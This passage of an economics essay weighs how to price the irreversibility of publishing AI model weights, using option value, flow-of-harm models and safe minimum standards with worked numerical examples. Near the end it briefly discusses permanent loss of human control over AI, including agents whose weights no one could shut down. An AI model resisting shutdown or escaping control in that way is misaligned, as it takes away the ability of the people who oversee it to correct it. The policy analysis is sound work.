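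Quasi-option value is greatest when the lab's information is least helpful in deciding whether to release. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015), which restates these ideas in terms of financial options, identifies it as the smaller of two option prices. In the example, these are the expected gain from releasing later if the outcome is good, 16, and the expected loss avoided if it is bad, 12. Quasi-option value peaks at a 25 per cent chance of the bad outcome, where both prices equal 15. It approaches zero as the lab becomes sure of either outcome, because a lab that already knows the outcome learns nothing by waiting.

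### How large the charge should be

These values also determine the size of the one-time charge. Suppose a planner's analysis contains only two policies, "release now" and "never release", worth 14 and 0. If the planner subtracts a charge of 16 from the value of releasing now, that value falls to −2 and the planner correctly withholds the weights. The charge equals QOV + SOV, which is everything the lab could expect to gain by revisiting the decision in period two.

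Any charge above 14 would produce the right choice here, but only a charge of 16 works for every possible gain in period one. If that gain were 13 instead of 10, releasing now would be worth 17 and waiting would still be worth 16. A charge of 16 would leave release ahead by 1, but a charge of 20, set higher out of caution, would wrongly prevent it.

The right charge also depends on which policies the analysis includes. If it lists "release in period two, whatever happens", worth 4, it already counts the simple option value. The charge should then be only the quasi-option value of 12. This reduces the value of releasing now to 14 − 12 = 2, which is less than 4, so the planner again waits. Commey's list of policies includes publication after a fixed delay, so a charge derived this way would leave out the simple option value. If the analysis also lists "wait, learn and then decide", worth 16,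 the planner can compare that directly with 14, and the charge should be zero.

Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, describes the part of the charge that comes from learning as a corrective tax. The tax leads a decision-maker who ignores future information to make the choice that a better-informed analysis would recommend. In the simplest case, it equals the expected loss from outcomes in which the decision-maker would reverse the decision if possible. Here, the lab would want the weights back only after the bad outcome, so the tax is 0.2 × 60 = 12.

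The 12 units that reduce the net present value from 26 to 14 are the expected harm from release. The tax is for the lab's failure to use a way of avoiding that harm, so it does not count the harm twice. Both deductions belong in the decision, but the result, −2, is not the total effect of the release on welfare. It means that releasing now is 2 units worse than waiting. Releasing the weights still leaves people 14 units better off than if the lab never released them.

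The correct tax, 12 in the example, also differs from the most a lab should pay for information. A lab that expected to learn nothing would release the weights now and get 14. If it knew it would learn the outcome by period two, it would wait and get 16, so it should pay at most 2 for the research that reveals the outcome. Fisher and Hanemann (1989) prove in *Option Value* that the value of learning after withholding, here 12, is always at least as large as this overall value of information.

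A charge of 16 also assumes that the lab will return to the decision. If it withholds the weights and then forgets about them, it gets 0, which is worse than the 14 from immediate release. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of when companies should adopt AI, repeats a warning from earlier work on investment that a delayed decision counts as an option only if there is a credible right to act later and a meaningful decision to make. A lab that wants credit for keeping its options open should be able to say when it will decide and what evidence would lead it to publish.

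### The Dixit–Pindyck value

Economists who study investment use a different measure, named after Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, whose 1994 book made it popular. The Dixit–Pindyck option value is the best the decision-maker can do when able to wait and learn, minus the best possible result of a now-or-never choice:

DPOV = max{V(1), V_L(0)} − max{V(1), V_N(0)}

In the example, this value is max{14, 16} − max{14, 0} = 2. Traeger's rule is to postpone the decision if the value is positive. If it is zero, the rule is to act now when the net present value is positive and drop the project when the net present value is negative.

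The Dixit–Pindyck value is convenient for deciding whether to wait, but it is the wrong amount to charge for release. A planner who subtracted 2 from the net present value of 14 would get 12 and release the weights, which is the mistake the charge is supposed to prevent. When waiting is the best choice and the net present value of immediate release is positive, the Dixit–Pindyck value equals QOV + SOV − NPV. This formula already includes the net present value, so subtracting the result from the net present value counts it twice.

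Dixit and Pindyck's example of a widget factory shows how far apart the three option values can be. The factory costs 1,600 to build and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for 200 now, and from next year the price will be either 100 or 300 for ever, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building now has a net present value of 600. Committing now to build next year is worth 545, and waiting to see the price is worth 773. The quasi-option value is therefore about 227, the simple option value is 545 and the Dixit–Pindyck value is 173.

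An investor who deducted only 173 from 600 would build at once and be worse off. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* quotes Dixit and Pindyck's instruction to treat the lost option as part of the cost of the investment. The option lost by building is worth the full 773, so the total cost is 1,600 + 773 = 2,373. That exceeds the revenue, which is worth 2,200, so the investor should wait. The charge of 16 on the release of weights is calculated the same way.

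The terms are easy to confuse because the OECD uses "quasi-option value" for the gain from waiting over the better of the two immediate commitments. In the lab example, that gain is 2, whereas Traeger's quasi-option value is 12. Economists have confused the measures too. Anthony Fisher argued in 2000 that the two measures were equivalent, Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that they usually are not, and Fisher conceded the point. The paper on financial options favors the Dixit–Pindyck value for practical work. Traeger agrees that it gives a simpler decision rule but recommends the other two values for understanding the trade-offs. An analyst who needs a charge, however, must use QOV + SOV.

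### Freeman's objection

Freeman (1984), in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, disputed the claims that quasi-option value is always positive and that the prospect of learning always strengthens the case for waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, replied that the first objection confused two quantities. Quasi-option value, V_L(0) − V_P(0), can never be negative, but the net benefit of preservation, V_L(0) − V(1), can be, because it also includes what the planner gives up by waiting.

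If the lab's gain in period one rises from 10 to 15, releasing now is worth 19 and waiting is still worth 16, so the net benefit of waiting is −3. But the quasi-option value is still 12, because the lab would learn just as much by waiting. The lab should release the weights anyway, since that information is worth less than the 15 units it would miss by waiting.

A high discount rate can produce the same result. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and is equally likely to return 4 or nothing. Acting now is worth 1. Waiting to learn the return is worth 1.5 before discounting, so waiting is better only if the planner values a unit next period at more than two thirds of a unit today. A less patient planner should act immediately, even though quasi-option value is still positive.

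Fisher and Hanemann's reply therefore defends the claim that a planner who ignores future information always understates the advantage of keeping the option open. This is a narrower claim than some advocates of caution might like, because correcting the error does not always change the decision. Arrow and Fisher made the same point in 1974, when they treated irreversibility as a reduction in a project's benefits, to be weighed against its costs in the usual way.

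Freeman also pointed out correctly, as Miller and Lad did independently, that sometimes a planner can learn about the consequences of development only by developing. An oil company, for instance, may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil under the seabed. Fisher and Hanemann accept that this strengthens the case for some development. But they argue that it is the less common case in environmental decisions, because people usually learn what wild land is worth from research that doesn't require building on it. For example, a botanist can test a plant for medicinal properties while the forest is still standing.

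The amount of development needed to learn the answer also matters. Freeman assumed that any amount, however small, would reveal it, in which case a planner might develop a little and stop. Publishing weights can't be done on a small scale in this way, because one public copy is enough to supply everybody. Hosted access comes closer, because the provider can learn from it and still close the service, though it may reveal little about what people do after removing a model's safeguards. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model of regulation and warns that learning by doing may lead society to irreversibly scale up a dangerous technology.

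Fisher and Hanemann also agreed with Freeman that quasi-option value is "not a magnitude which can be estimated separately". It comes out of an analysis of the whole sequence of decisions. Freeman and two co-authors later concluded that a planner who already knows the best sequence has no reason to calculate quasi-option value, and the OECD endorses this conclusion. In the example, calculating the charge of 16 requires first working out that waiting is worth 16, and it is then simpler to compare 16 with 14.

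This seriously limits the charge's usefulness, but the charge can still help when the person who works out the value of waiting is not the person who decides. A regulator might estimate that value for a class of models and apply the resulting charge to labs whose own analyses compare only releasing now with never releasing. An analyst may also be given such a comparison and need to correct it.

### What can still be decided after release

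In Traeger's model, release is completely irreversible. Once the weights are out, the lab can't act on anything it learns, so the value of releasing now is the same whether or not the lab expects to learn more. After a real release, some decisions remain open. Defenders can patch software after they discover how attackers are using the AI model, and hosting sites can remove files.

Fisher and Hanemann's 1986 paper offers a way to include these decisions. Their correction is the value of later information if the planner takes one course, minus its value if the planner takes the other. Suppose that learning of the bad outcome would allow defenders to take emergency measures that reduce the loss from 60 to 40, and that these measures are too expensive to take without this information. Information is then worth 0.2 × 20 = 4 even after a release, so the correction for learning falls from 12 to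 8. Adding the simple option value of 4 brings the total charge to 12, which is less than the net present value of 14, so the lab should now release the weights. A direct comparison confirms this, because releasing now is worth 10 + 16 − 8 = 18 and waiting is worth 16.

The charge should therefore reflect how much a release reduces people's ability to respond, which cannot be determined just from the copies being permanent. The example also favours waiting by assuming that the lab learns the whole truth by period two and that withholding the weights prevents the entire loss. Slower learning or an equally capable substitute would reduce the charge.

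Arrow and Fisher's original result is cleanest when the planner must develop either everything or nothing, an assumption that suits model weights better than land. A lab can vary who gets access to a hosted model, but publishing a particular set of weights is close to all or nothing. Hanemann found that some conclusions need modification when the planner can develop any fraction of the land, though *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the prospect of learning favours caution more widely than economists had recognised.

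### Estimates from land and water

Fisher and Hanemann's 1989 paper shows how an analyst might put a money value on the option. A wild relative of maize grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, and breeders hoped to use it to create a perennial crop that farmers would not have to replant. Developing the area before anyone found the plant would have destroyed that possibility. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25 per cent chance that preservation would bring any benefit, up to $6.82 billion, and a 90 per cent chance that development would bring any benefit, up to $7 billion.

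The expected future benefits were $3.111 billion for development and $0.763 billion for preservation. The value of learning before deciding was still $0.328 billion, so development should go ahead at once only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that. The authors call the example partly hypothetical and admit that the plant had already been found when they made the calculation.

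The example also shows how much the size of a charge depends on which options are compared. The $0.328 billion is quasi-option value alone. If the planner could only develop now or preserve the land forever, the charge would also have to include the simple option value, which is 3.111 − 0.763 = $2.348 billion. That would make the charge about eight times as large for the same land and plant.

Other estimates differ on whether learning is usually important. According to the OECD, Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty justified conserving more of Costa Rica's forests, but mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to other countries. Corrigan and colleagues surveyed people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa, and found that they wanted compensation for committing now instead of waiting a year to learn more. The compensation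 was more than 75 per cent of what they would pay for the improvement on average, but the survey had only 158 respondents. An analyst pricing a release of weights has no good reason to assume in advance that the option to decide later is worth a great deal or almost nothing.

### A precautionary principle with a price

Sunstein turned the economists' idea into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this rule, regulators who are uncertain about the likelihood or timing of an irreversible loss should be willing to pay a premium, equal to the option value, to keep their options open. The rule is therefore stricter than an ordinary comparison of expected benefits and harms, but less strict than a ban on anything that might do permanent damage.

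A regulator applying the principle to the lab in the example would accept the loss of 10 units in period one, because keeping the choice open is worth 12. If people would lose 13 units by waiting, the principle would allow the release. The regulator would therefore have to ask the lab what users would gain from having the weights now, as well as what might go wrong.

The principle can favour early action as well as delay. When Sunstein applies it to climate change, keeping options open means cutting emissions before scientists have settled every question. Fisher and Hanemann reach a similar conclusion about polluted lakes. A government that controls pollution now can relax the controls if the lake turns out to have been safe, but if it waits and the lake suffers permanent damage, later controls cannot restore it. The premium is a reason to protect a lake early and to publish model weights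 later, provided that withholding the weights preserves the choice.

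## The case for counting persistent harm only as a flow

Some economists who model dangerous technologies make no separate deduction for irreversibility and still recommend a great deal of caution. In their models, irreversibility determines how long a harm lasts and whether anybody can stop it. A harm that nobody can stop reduces welfare for more years than one that somebody can stop, so its present value is larger. Once the analyst has estimated that present value, a one-time deduction for the same harm would count it twice.

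### A technology that some users cannot give up

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this approach to generative AI. The paper models an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one. The new technology improves faster, but it may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. After a disaster, only some sectors can go back to the old technology. Schools, for instance, might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

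Three numbers describe the risk:

- **μ (mu)** is the probability that a disaster will ever happen, given that none has happened yet.
- **λ (lambda)** is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if there is going to be one. A rate of 0.1 means an average wait of ten years.
- **η (eta)** is the probability that a sector using the new technology when the disaster strikes cannot switch back.

The product μλ is the chance per year of a disaster, and μλη is the chance per year that a given sector gets stuck with a harmful technology.

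With the old technology, a sector produces Q_O a year, where Q_O is the technology's quality. With the new one, it produces αQ_N, where Q_N is the new technology's quality and α measures how well it suits that sector. After a disaster, the new technology also causes damage of δQ_N a year, so a more capable technology does more damage. In the main version of the model, δ is at least as large as α. The damage is then at least as large as the new technology's output, and a planner would go back to the old technology wherever possible.

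Before a disaster, the planner should use the new technology in a sector only if

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη · [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) − (α − δ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the yearly gain from the new technology. The square brackets contain the present value of a stuck sector's loss, which is the output it could have had from the old technology minus what it gets instead. The second term is negative when damage exceeds output, which makes the loss larger. The old and new technologies improve at rates g_O and g_N. A flow that starts at x, grows at rate g and is discounted at rate ρ has a present value of x/(ρ − g), provided that ρ is larger than g, whereas a constant flow has a present value of x/ρ.

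Acemoglu and Lensman's earlier working paper, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), gives the same condition. The published version reverses a result about when adoption speeds up but leaves this condition unchanged.

Irreversibility enters the condition only through η. A sector that can switch back to the old technology does so as soon as a disaster strikes, so it loses nothing. If η were zero, the planner should therefore use the new technology whenever it produced more than the old one, however bad a disaster would be.

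### A worked case

Suppose both technologies have a quality of 1 today, α is 1.2 and δ is 2. The old technology improves at 1 per cent a year and the new one at 3 per cent, and the discount rate is 5 per cent. Both μ and λ are 0.1, so there is a 10 per cent chance that a disaster ever happens and about a 1 per cent chance that it happens in the next year.

The new technology gains 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 a year. A stuck sector would lose the old technology's output, worth 1/(0.05 − 0.01) = 25. It would also suffer net damage of 0.8 a year, growing at 3 per cent, which is worth 0.8/(0.05 − 0.03) = 40. The total loss is 65.

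If η is 0.5, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 65 = 0.325 a year, which is more than the gain of 0.2, so the planner should keep the old technology for now. If η is 0.2, the expected loss is only 0.13 and the planner should adopt the new one. The decision changes at an η of 0.2/0.65, or about 0.31. The disaster is equally likely and equally harmful in both cases, so the decisions differ only because the chance of being unable to stop differs.

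The assumption that a sector can switch back instantly is unrealistic, because people usually suffer some harm before anyone reacts, but the assumption makes little difference here. If switching back took a year, the expected loss at η = 0.2 would rise by only about 0.014 a year.

An analyst could apply the condition to an AI model by assigning an η close to 1 to open-weight release and a low but nonzero η to controlled access, since the model could still be stolen or distilled. At η = 1, the expected loss is 0.65 a year, more than three times the gain, so the analyst would reject the release without subtracting any one-time charge.

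Acemoglu and Lensman's model does not exactly fit the case of copied weights. In the model, a stuck sector would stop if it could, whereas people who misuse copied weights do not want to stop. The model's planner can also drop the new technology freely until a disaster strikes, while a lab cannot take weights back even on the first day. This second difference does not affect the condition, because the case for the new technology only gets stronger as long as no disaster happens. A planner who adopted it at the right time would therefore have no reason to go back before a disaster.

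Faster improvement in the new technology can call for more caution. If it improved at 4 per cent a year instead of 3, the net damage would be worth 0.8/0.01 = 80 and the total loss would be 105. At η = 0.2 the expected loss would then be 0.21 a year, just above the gain, so the planner should wait.

Adoption is very slow in Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration. They set η at 0.5, let yearly damage range from one to five times a sector's output, and start with a 20 per cent probability of disaster. It then takes about 40 years for every sector to adopt a technology that improves at 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves at 3.8 per cent. They assumed the value of η and got the 20 per cent by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, so these figures are not forecasts. But the illustration shows that an analyst can leave out a one-time charge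 and still take irreversibility very seriously.

### When being stuck stops mattering

A sector permanently stuck with a new technology may lose from it only temporarily. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in their *Online Appendix*, consider cases in which the technology's output eventually grows enough to outweigh the harm, so the planner would want to use it again. The stuck sector then loses only during the years in which it would otherwise have used the old technology.

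The table applies their formulas to the worked case, with three different assumptions about the damage after a disaster.

| Yearly damage after a disaster | How long the planner would prefer the old technology | Present value of the loss from being stuck | Adopt now if η is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, growing with the technology | For ever | 65 | 0.31 |
| 2, constant | About 35 years | 21.7 | 0.92 |
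| 0.5, growing with the technology | About 18 years | 2.25 | Any value |

The sector is permanently stuck in every row, so a charge based on permanence alone would be the same in each, even though the largest loss is almost 30 times the smallest.

Copies of model weights may likewise last forever but do serious harm for only a few years, if defenders fix the weaknesses that attackers exploit. Published weights do not improve by themselves, so it may be more accurate to assume that their damage stays constant than that it grows with the technology. But people may get better at altering and using them. An analyst who counts only flows has to estimate how the harm will change, which is much harder than observing that nobody can recall the copies.

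### Counting the same loss twice

The main objection to a separate deduction for persistence is that the analysis may already include the loss. In the worked case with η = 0.2, the expected loss of 0.13 a year covers all the consequences of being stuck. An analyst who deducted the same amount again for persistence would get a loss of 0.26, which exceeds the gain of 0.2, and would wrongly reject the technology.

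Commey's baseline numbers suggest how large the overlap could be. Opportunistic misuse of safeguarded weights causes harm of 0.236 a year for ever, which has a present value of 0.67 at Commey's discount rate. About half of that, 0.33, comes from misuse more than two years after the release. Suppose an analyst set the one-time charge equal to the harm the copies would do after the first two years, by which time a lab might want them back. The charge would be 0.33, close to Commey's 0.38, but the flow already includes all of that harm.

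Commey's rule excludes ordinary misuse from the charge, so the 0.38 must represent something else. Commey does not break that figure down, but suggests that a future version of the model could make rare losses depend on the weights remaining available. That would turn at least part of the charge into a flow.

An analyst can also count lost flexibility twice. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner is free to wait. At η = 0.5 the condition fails today, but if no disaster happens, the planner grows more confident that none is coming and the new technology's advantage grows. The condition holds after about 2.6 years. Waiting until then gives up some gains in return for a smaller risk of getting stuck, and the planner already takes that benefit into account. Adding quasi-option value, the value of learning before an irreversible step, would count it again and delay adoption for too long.

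A charge can still be appropriate for a private firm that ignores part of the damage. Suppose that η is 0.5 and a firm bears only 1.4 of the 2 units of yearly damage. Its expected loss is 0.175 a year, so it adopts the new technology to gain 0.2, even though society's expected loss is 0.325. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a tax equal to the expected damage that the firm ignores, which here is 0.15 a year. The tax is higher in sectors that are more likely to get stuck, so it charges the firm for irreversibility. A regulator could use such a tax to change what a lab does. But society's 0.325 already includes the taxed damage, so an analyst who also subtracted the tax from welfare would count that damage twice.

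### A test for the one-time charge

Two questions can settle whether a loss belongs in I:

1. Would the power to recall every copy have prevented the loss?
2. Is the loss missing from the rest of the analysis, including both the flows and the policies that the planner can choose?

The loss belongs in I only if the answer to both questions is yes.

The term I excludes misuse of downloaded copies if the flow already includes it. It also excludes a death caused with a hosted model, because the provider's ability to withdraw the model did not prevent the death.

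Suppose instead that the analyst has projected harm for only ten years because the later effects seemed too uncertain. Harm that the copies do after year ten could then go into I. If it continued at 11 units a year, then at a discount rate of 5 per cent its present value would be 11/0.05 × e^(−0.5), or about 133 units. The analyst could also extend the flow and get the same total. Either way, the analyst must also count the benefits after year ten, or the comparison will be biased against release.

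Lost flexibility belongs in I only if the policies in the analysis do not already let the planner wait, learn and respond. An analyst who cannot say what loss a proposed charge represents should leave it out, because nobody can check whether the analysis already counts the same loss elsewhere.

### Official doubts about option value

US regulators have raised a similar worry about double counting. In November 2004 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a rule on cooling water intakes at industrial plants, which kill large numbers of fish. In the Federal Register proposal, *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System* (2004), EPA analyzed the rule's benefits, including those to commercial and recreational fishing and the value people place on species they will never use. In a footnote, however, EPA (2004) declined to assess option value as a distinct item because it "cannot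 be a separate component of value".

EPA was quoting a 2003 book by Freeman, the economist who had disputed some claims about quasi-option value in 1984, so its doubt does not independently support his. The reasoning appears in a later edition of the book, *The Measurement of Environmental and Resource Values*, by Freeman, Herriges and Kling. It concerns a different kind of option value, based on what people are willing to pay for the chance to use something later.

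Suppose a person has an even chance of wanting to visit a park next year, and the visit would be worth 40 to them. Its expected value is 20. If the park offered guaranteed access for a fixed payment now, the person might pay 23 to avoid the risk of missing out. Option value in this sense is the difference, 3. But 20 and 23 are two measures of the same benefit, so an analyst who has counted 23 cannot add another 3. Calculating the 3 from the expected value of 20 requires first finding out that the person would pay 23. Richard Schmalensee proved in 1972 that the difference can also be negative.

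Official practice has varied. According to Freeman and colleagues, EPA's 1983 guidelines allowed analysts to include option value among a regulation's benefits, but its 2000 guidelines did not mention it. Sunstein cites a 1989 federal appeals court ruling as authority that officials must consider option value when they assess damage to natural resources, and several federal notices from 1994 and 1995 in which agencies paid attention to it.

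The objection to this kind of option value does not apply to quasi-option value. The gap between 20 and 23 depends on the person's attitude to risk, so it would disappear if they cared only about expected values. Quasi-option value would remain, because it comes from what a planner can learn. Sunstein describes the two ideas as closely related, which may be why people confuse them. EPA's footnote gives a regulator good reason not to add 3 to 23, but no reason to ignore what it might learn by waiting.

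### The value of changing course

Fisher and Hanemann accept part of the double-counting objection. They agree that when an analysis properly accounts for future information, quasi-option value is not a separate benefit in the way that a species' existence value is separate from its use value. They defend quasi-option value only as a correction for analyses that use expected values and ignore what a planner could learn by waiting.

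An analysis that contains only flows can need the same correction. Suppose a lab could either publish a model's weights or offer the model through a hosted service, and either policy would bring benefits of 20 units a year. Under both, the yearly harm will be 5 units with probability 0.8 and 35 with probability 0.2, so the expected harm is 11 units a year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, each policy has an expected welfare of (20 − 11)/0.05 = 180 units.

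Suppose that after five years everyone learns how harmful the model is. If the harm is 35 a year, the provider can close the hosted service and save people a net loss of 15 a year from then on. That saving is worth 300 units in year five and 233.6 today. There is a 20 per cent chance that the provider will need to close the service, so being able to close it is worth 46.7. Hosting the model is therefore worth 226.7, while publishing the weights is still worth 180.

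The flow analysis valued the published weights correctly but undervalued the hosted service, because it assumed that the provider would keep the service open whatever happened. A charge of 46.7 on publication would correct the comparison, but so would replacing the policy "host the model" with "host the model and close it after five years if the harm is high". Under the more detailed policy, expected benefits fall from 20 to 16 after year five, and expected harm from 11 to 4. Adding up those flows gives the same 226.7 without any charge.

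Acemoglu and Lensman avoid the mistake because their planner reacts to bad news by switching back wherever possible. They make this easy by assuming a disaster is a single event that everyone recognises at once. A provider is more likely to receive scattered reports of misuse and to disagree with outsiders about what the reports mean.

An analyst who counts only flows therefore has to predict what each decision-maker would do after learning more. This is fairly simple for published weights, because the lab can do little. It is harder to predict whether a provider would close a profitable service that turned out to be harmful. If the provider would keep it open, the 46.7 disappears, and in this example hosting the model is worth no more than publishing its weights.

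## The case for limits instead of prices

A charge, an option value and a flow of harm all turn an irreversible loss into an amount that a large enough benefit can outweigh. Some economists and legal scholars think that a few losses should not enter the sum in this way. They would have the analyst first reject every policy that carries too great a risk of such a loss, and only then rank the remaining policies by welfare:

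choose the policy r with the highest W_r, provided that p_r ≤ p*

Here p_r is the probability that policy r leads to the loss, and p* is the highest probability the decision-maker will accept. In the earlier hypothetical, open-weight release was worth 180 units and controlled access 120. Suppose that release carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster not counted in those figures, that controlled access carries almost none, and that p* is 1 in 10,000. The analyst then rejects release, and would do so even if its other effects were worth 18,000 units. A policy that passes the test may still carry a small risk of disaster, and the analyst should count that risk as expected harm when ranking the policy.

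### Losses that money does not replace

Much of the moral appeal of limits comes from Sunstein's second meaning of irreversibility, the loss of something distinctive. Sunstein calls distinctive goods incommensurable, meaning people do not value them on the same scale as money or each other. Someone who saw a child, a friendship and a beach as equivalent to sums of money would misunderstand all three. An artificial watercourse is no substitute for a wild river, because people value the river partly for its origins and history.

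People still make trade-offs with such goods. Parents take only some of the precautions that could protect their children, and a government that decides how much to spend on saving a species implicitly puts a value on it.

Sunstein attaches no fixed premium to distinctive losses. An analyst can calculate an option value from probabilities and payoffs, but can't work out how much to pay to avoid a loss just from knowing that it is distinctive. Sunstein instead asks decision-makers to keep in mind what kind of thing they might lose and not to dismiss it as one more cost. He admits that this is hard to put into practice. Incommensurability explains why people resist adding deaths to software savings, but it doesn't justify a limit without a further argument.

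One argument for limits comes from Sunstein's discussion of precommitment, which means giving up flexibility on purpose. Regulators may bind themselves in advance because they expect to face lobbying, short-sightedness or weakness of will. A lab that stands to profit from a release has similar reasons to bind itself. If it relies on a calculation, it can change the answer by lowering its estimate of a disaster's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and few outsiders could prove it wrong. The lab would find it harder to talk itself out of a limit that names a capability in advance, if outsiders can test for that capability.

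### The safe minimum standard

The economist S. V. Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a limit of this kind for natural resources in 1952. According to *Siegfried Von Ciriacy-Wantrup and His Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation* (Vaughn, 1997), he was concerned with renewable resources such as soil, water, plants and animals. Each can fall into a critical zone, where halting or reversing the decline is no longer economical. A species reaches this zone when too few animals or too little habitat remain for it to recover. Ciriacy-Wantrup wanted policy to keep every such resource out of its critical zone, and only then to look for the best level of use. He thought a safe minimum would be easier to achieve under uncertainty than an optimum.

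The later version, from Bishop's *Endangered Species and Uncertainty* (1978), calls for avoiding extinction unless the social costs of doing so are unacceptably large. Bishop treated how large is too large as a question of fairness between generations, because people alive today pay for preservation while later generations bear most of the risk of extinction.

Bishop and Scott, in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, call the standard a "soft constraint". The analyst imposes it, calculates its cost, and presents that cost to the public as a price tag. In the example above, the price tag for withholding the weights is 180 − 120 = 60 units. Other supporters of the standard would let a government relax it only after an unusually thorough decision process. In a conventional analysis, destroying biodiversity worth 90 cents to produce a dollar's worth of beef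 is a gain of ten cents. The standard is meant to prevent such trades from becoming routine, while still allowing people to give up a species for something much more important.

Bishop and Scott also describe a conventional estimate that shows why supporters of limits distrust such calculations. Simpson and Craft valued one more species, as a possible source of medicines, at about $33,000. By their figures, losing a quarter of all species would cost $111 billion, or about 0.01 per cent of gross world product. Bishop and Scott object that the estimate covers only medicines and assumes that one drug can usually replace another. They also argue from the law of trusts, which requires people who manage property for others to take fewer risks than they might take with their own. A lab that publishes weights likewise takes a risk mostly on behalf of other people.

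The standard fits copied weights fairly well, because a lab can stay out of the critical zone only by acting before publication. It fits less well on costs. Ciriacy-Wantrup believed that conserving renewable resources benefits many nations and harms none, and he expected the cost to be small if people acted early. Withholding a powerful model, however, may deprive millions of people of something useful. The exception for unacceptable costs would therefore apply more often to a lab that adopted the standard than to a wildlife agency.

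One of the early arguments for the standard also failed. Some supporters had used a rule from game theory, which is to pick the choice whose worst outcome is least bad. Ready and Bishop, in *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard*, found that two equally plausible versions of the game give opposite answers, one favouring preservation and the other extinction.

Model weights pose the same problem. Suppose an attack would cause a loss of 100 units and withholding the model causes a loss of 1. If withholding would certainly prevent the attack, but nobody knows whether an attacker exists, the worst possible loss is 100 after release and 1 after withholding, so the rule favours withholding. If an attacker certainly exists but might have a substitute for the model, the worst possible loss is still 100 after release, but it is 101 after withholding, because the attack could happen anyway.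 Because the rule ignores probabilities, it then favours release even if the attacker almost certainly has no substitute, which would be reckless.

### Catastrophes and fat tails

Sunstein's own rule for the gravest losses does take account of probability. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) argues that when catastrophe is possible, it makes sense to take precautions against the worst-case scenarios, for three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits in the distant future. And under uncertainty, nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

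The first two reasons are compatible with an ordinary welfare sum. A 1 in 10,000 chance of 100 million deaths is an expected loss of 10,000 lives, and an official who ignores it has miscalculated. Only the third reason calls for a different method. Sunstein also qualifies the principle, warning in a companion article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), that eliminating the worst-case scenario sometimes causes far more serious problems than it solves.

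The economist Martin Weitzman had a more technical reason to distrust the sum, which he set out most fully in a 2009 article on climate change. Some risks are fat-tailed, meaning that the probability of a loss falls only slowly as the loss gets larger. Extreme losses may then account for most of the expected value, whereas with a thin-tailed risk they are so improbable that they add almost nothing to it.

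Suppose that a release has a 1 per cent chance of causing a loss of 10 units, and that each loss ten times larger is only one-fifth as likely. The loss of 10 adds 0.1 to the expected harm, the loss of 100 adds 0.2, the loss of 1,000 adds 0.4, and so on. If the largest possible loss is a million units, the expected harm is 6.3. If it is a billion, the expected harm is 51.1, and half of that comes from the largest loss, which has a probability of about 1 in 39 million. Benefits of 20 units would outweigh the expected harm in the first case but not in the second, and no test of the model could show which case is real.

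Weitzman argued that ignorance creates fat tails, because someone with little data cannot rule out that the world is much more variable than it has looked. He combined this with the common economic assumption that welfare falls without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. On these assumptions, there is no limit to what society should give up now for a little more consumption in a catastrophe. Weitzman concluded that the answer may depend mainly on how the analyst caps the worst loss, not that society should spend everything on prevention.

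William Nordhaus, who also studied the economics of climate change, gave the best-known reply, that Weitzman's result depends on special assumptions and disappears if even the worst catastrophe reduces welfare by only a finite amount. People behave as if the damage is finite, since they do not spend nearly all of the world's income to remove a minute risk that an asteroid will end human life.

Nordhaus is right that a cap makes the sum finite, but it doesn't make the sum reliable. In the example, 6.3 and 51.1 are both finite but lead to opposite decisions. A limit on the probability of a large loss does better here because the analyst doesn't need to know the cap. The probability of losing at least 1,000 units is about 1 in 2,000 whether the worst loss is a million units or a billion. This is a good argument for limits, but only if the analyst can estimate the probability of a large loss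 more reliably than the size of the largest one.

### Which losses from copied weights qualify

A loss cannot qualify for a limit just because what is lost is unique. Every death is the loss of a unique person, so a limit on any risk of death would rule out cars and most medicines. The safe minimum standard also requires that the loss could be very large. Bishop and Scott say that a loss is larger the more people it affects and the more seriously it affects them, and they concede that where to draw the line is a matter of judgement. They reject percentages of world output as a guide because AIDS was plainly a grave loss even though its effect on world output must have been modest.

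Mass death meets both conditions. For example, an attacker could strip the safeguards from a downloaded model and use it to help make a pathogen that kills millions. Nobody could compensate the victims, and recalling the copies in time might have saved them.

The permanent loss of human control over AI is the other clear candidate. People can usually correct a bad policy later, but not if they no longer have the power to decide. Copied weights could contribute to this loss. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball's prediction that some AI agents will have no human owner, because their weights will not be stored in any one place where a person could shut them down. Weights that thousands of people already hold partly fit that description, but a copy does nothing until someone runs it, and most models cannot keep themselves running against human opposition.

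Ordinary fraud can be counted in the flow of harm instead of under the limit, because a bank can refund a stolen deposit and people routinely price and insure such losses. Attacks on hospitals or power grids are an intermediate case, since they may kill dozens of people but leave society able to recover. An analyst can count those deaths as expected harm, as governments do when they set road safety rules, and keep the limit for much larger losses.

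### A limit on superintelligence

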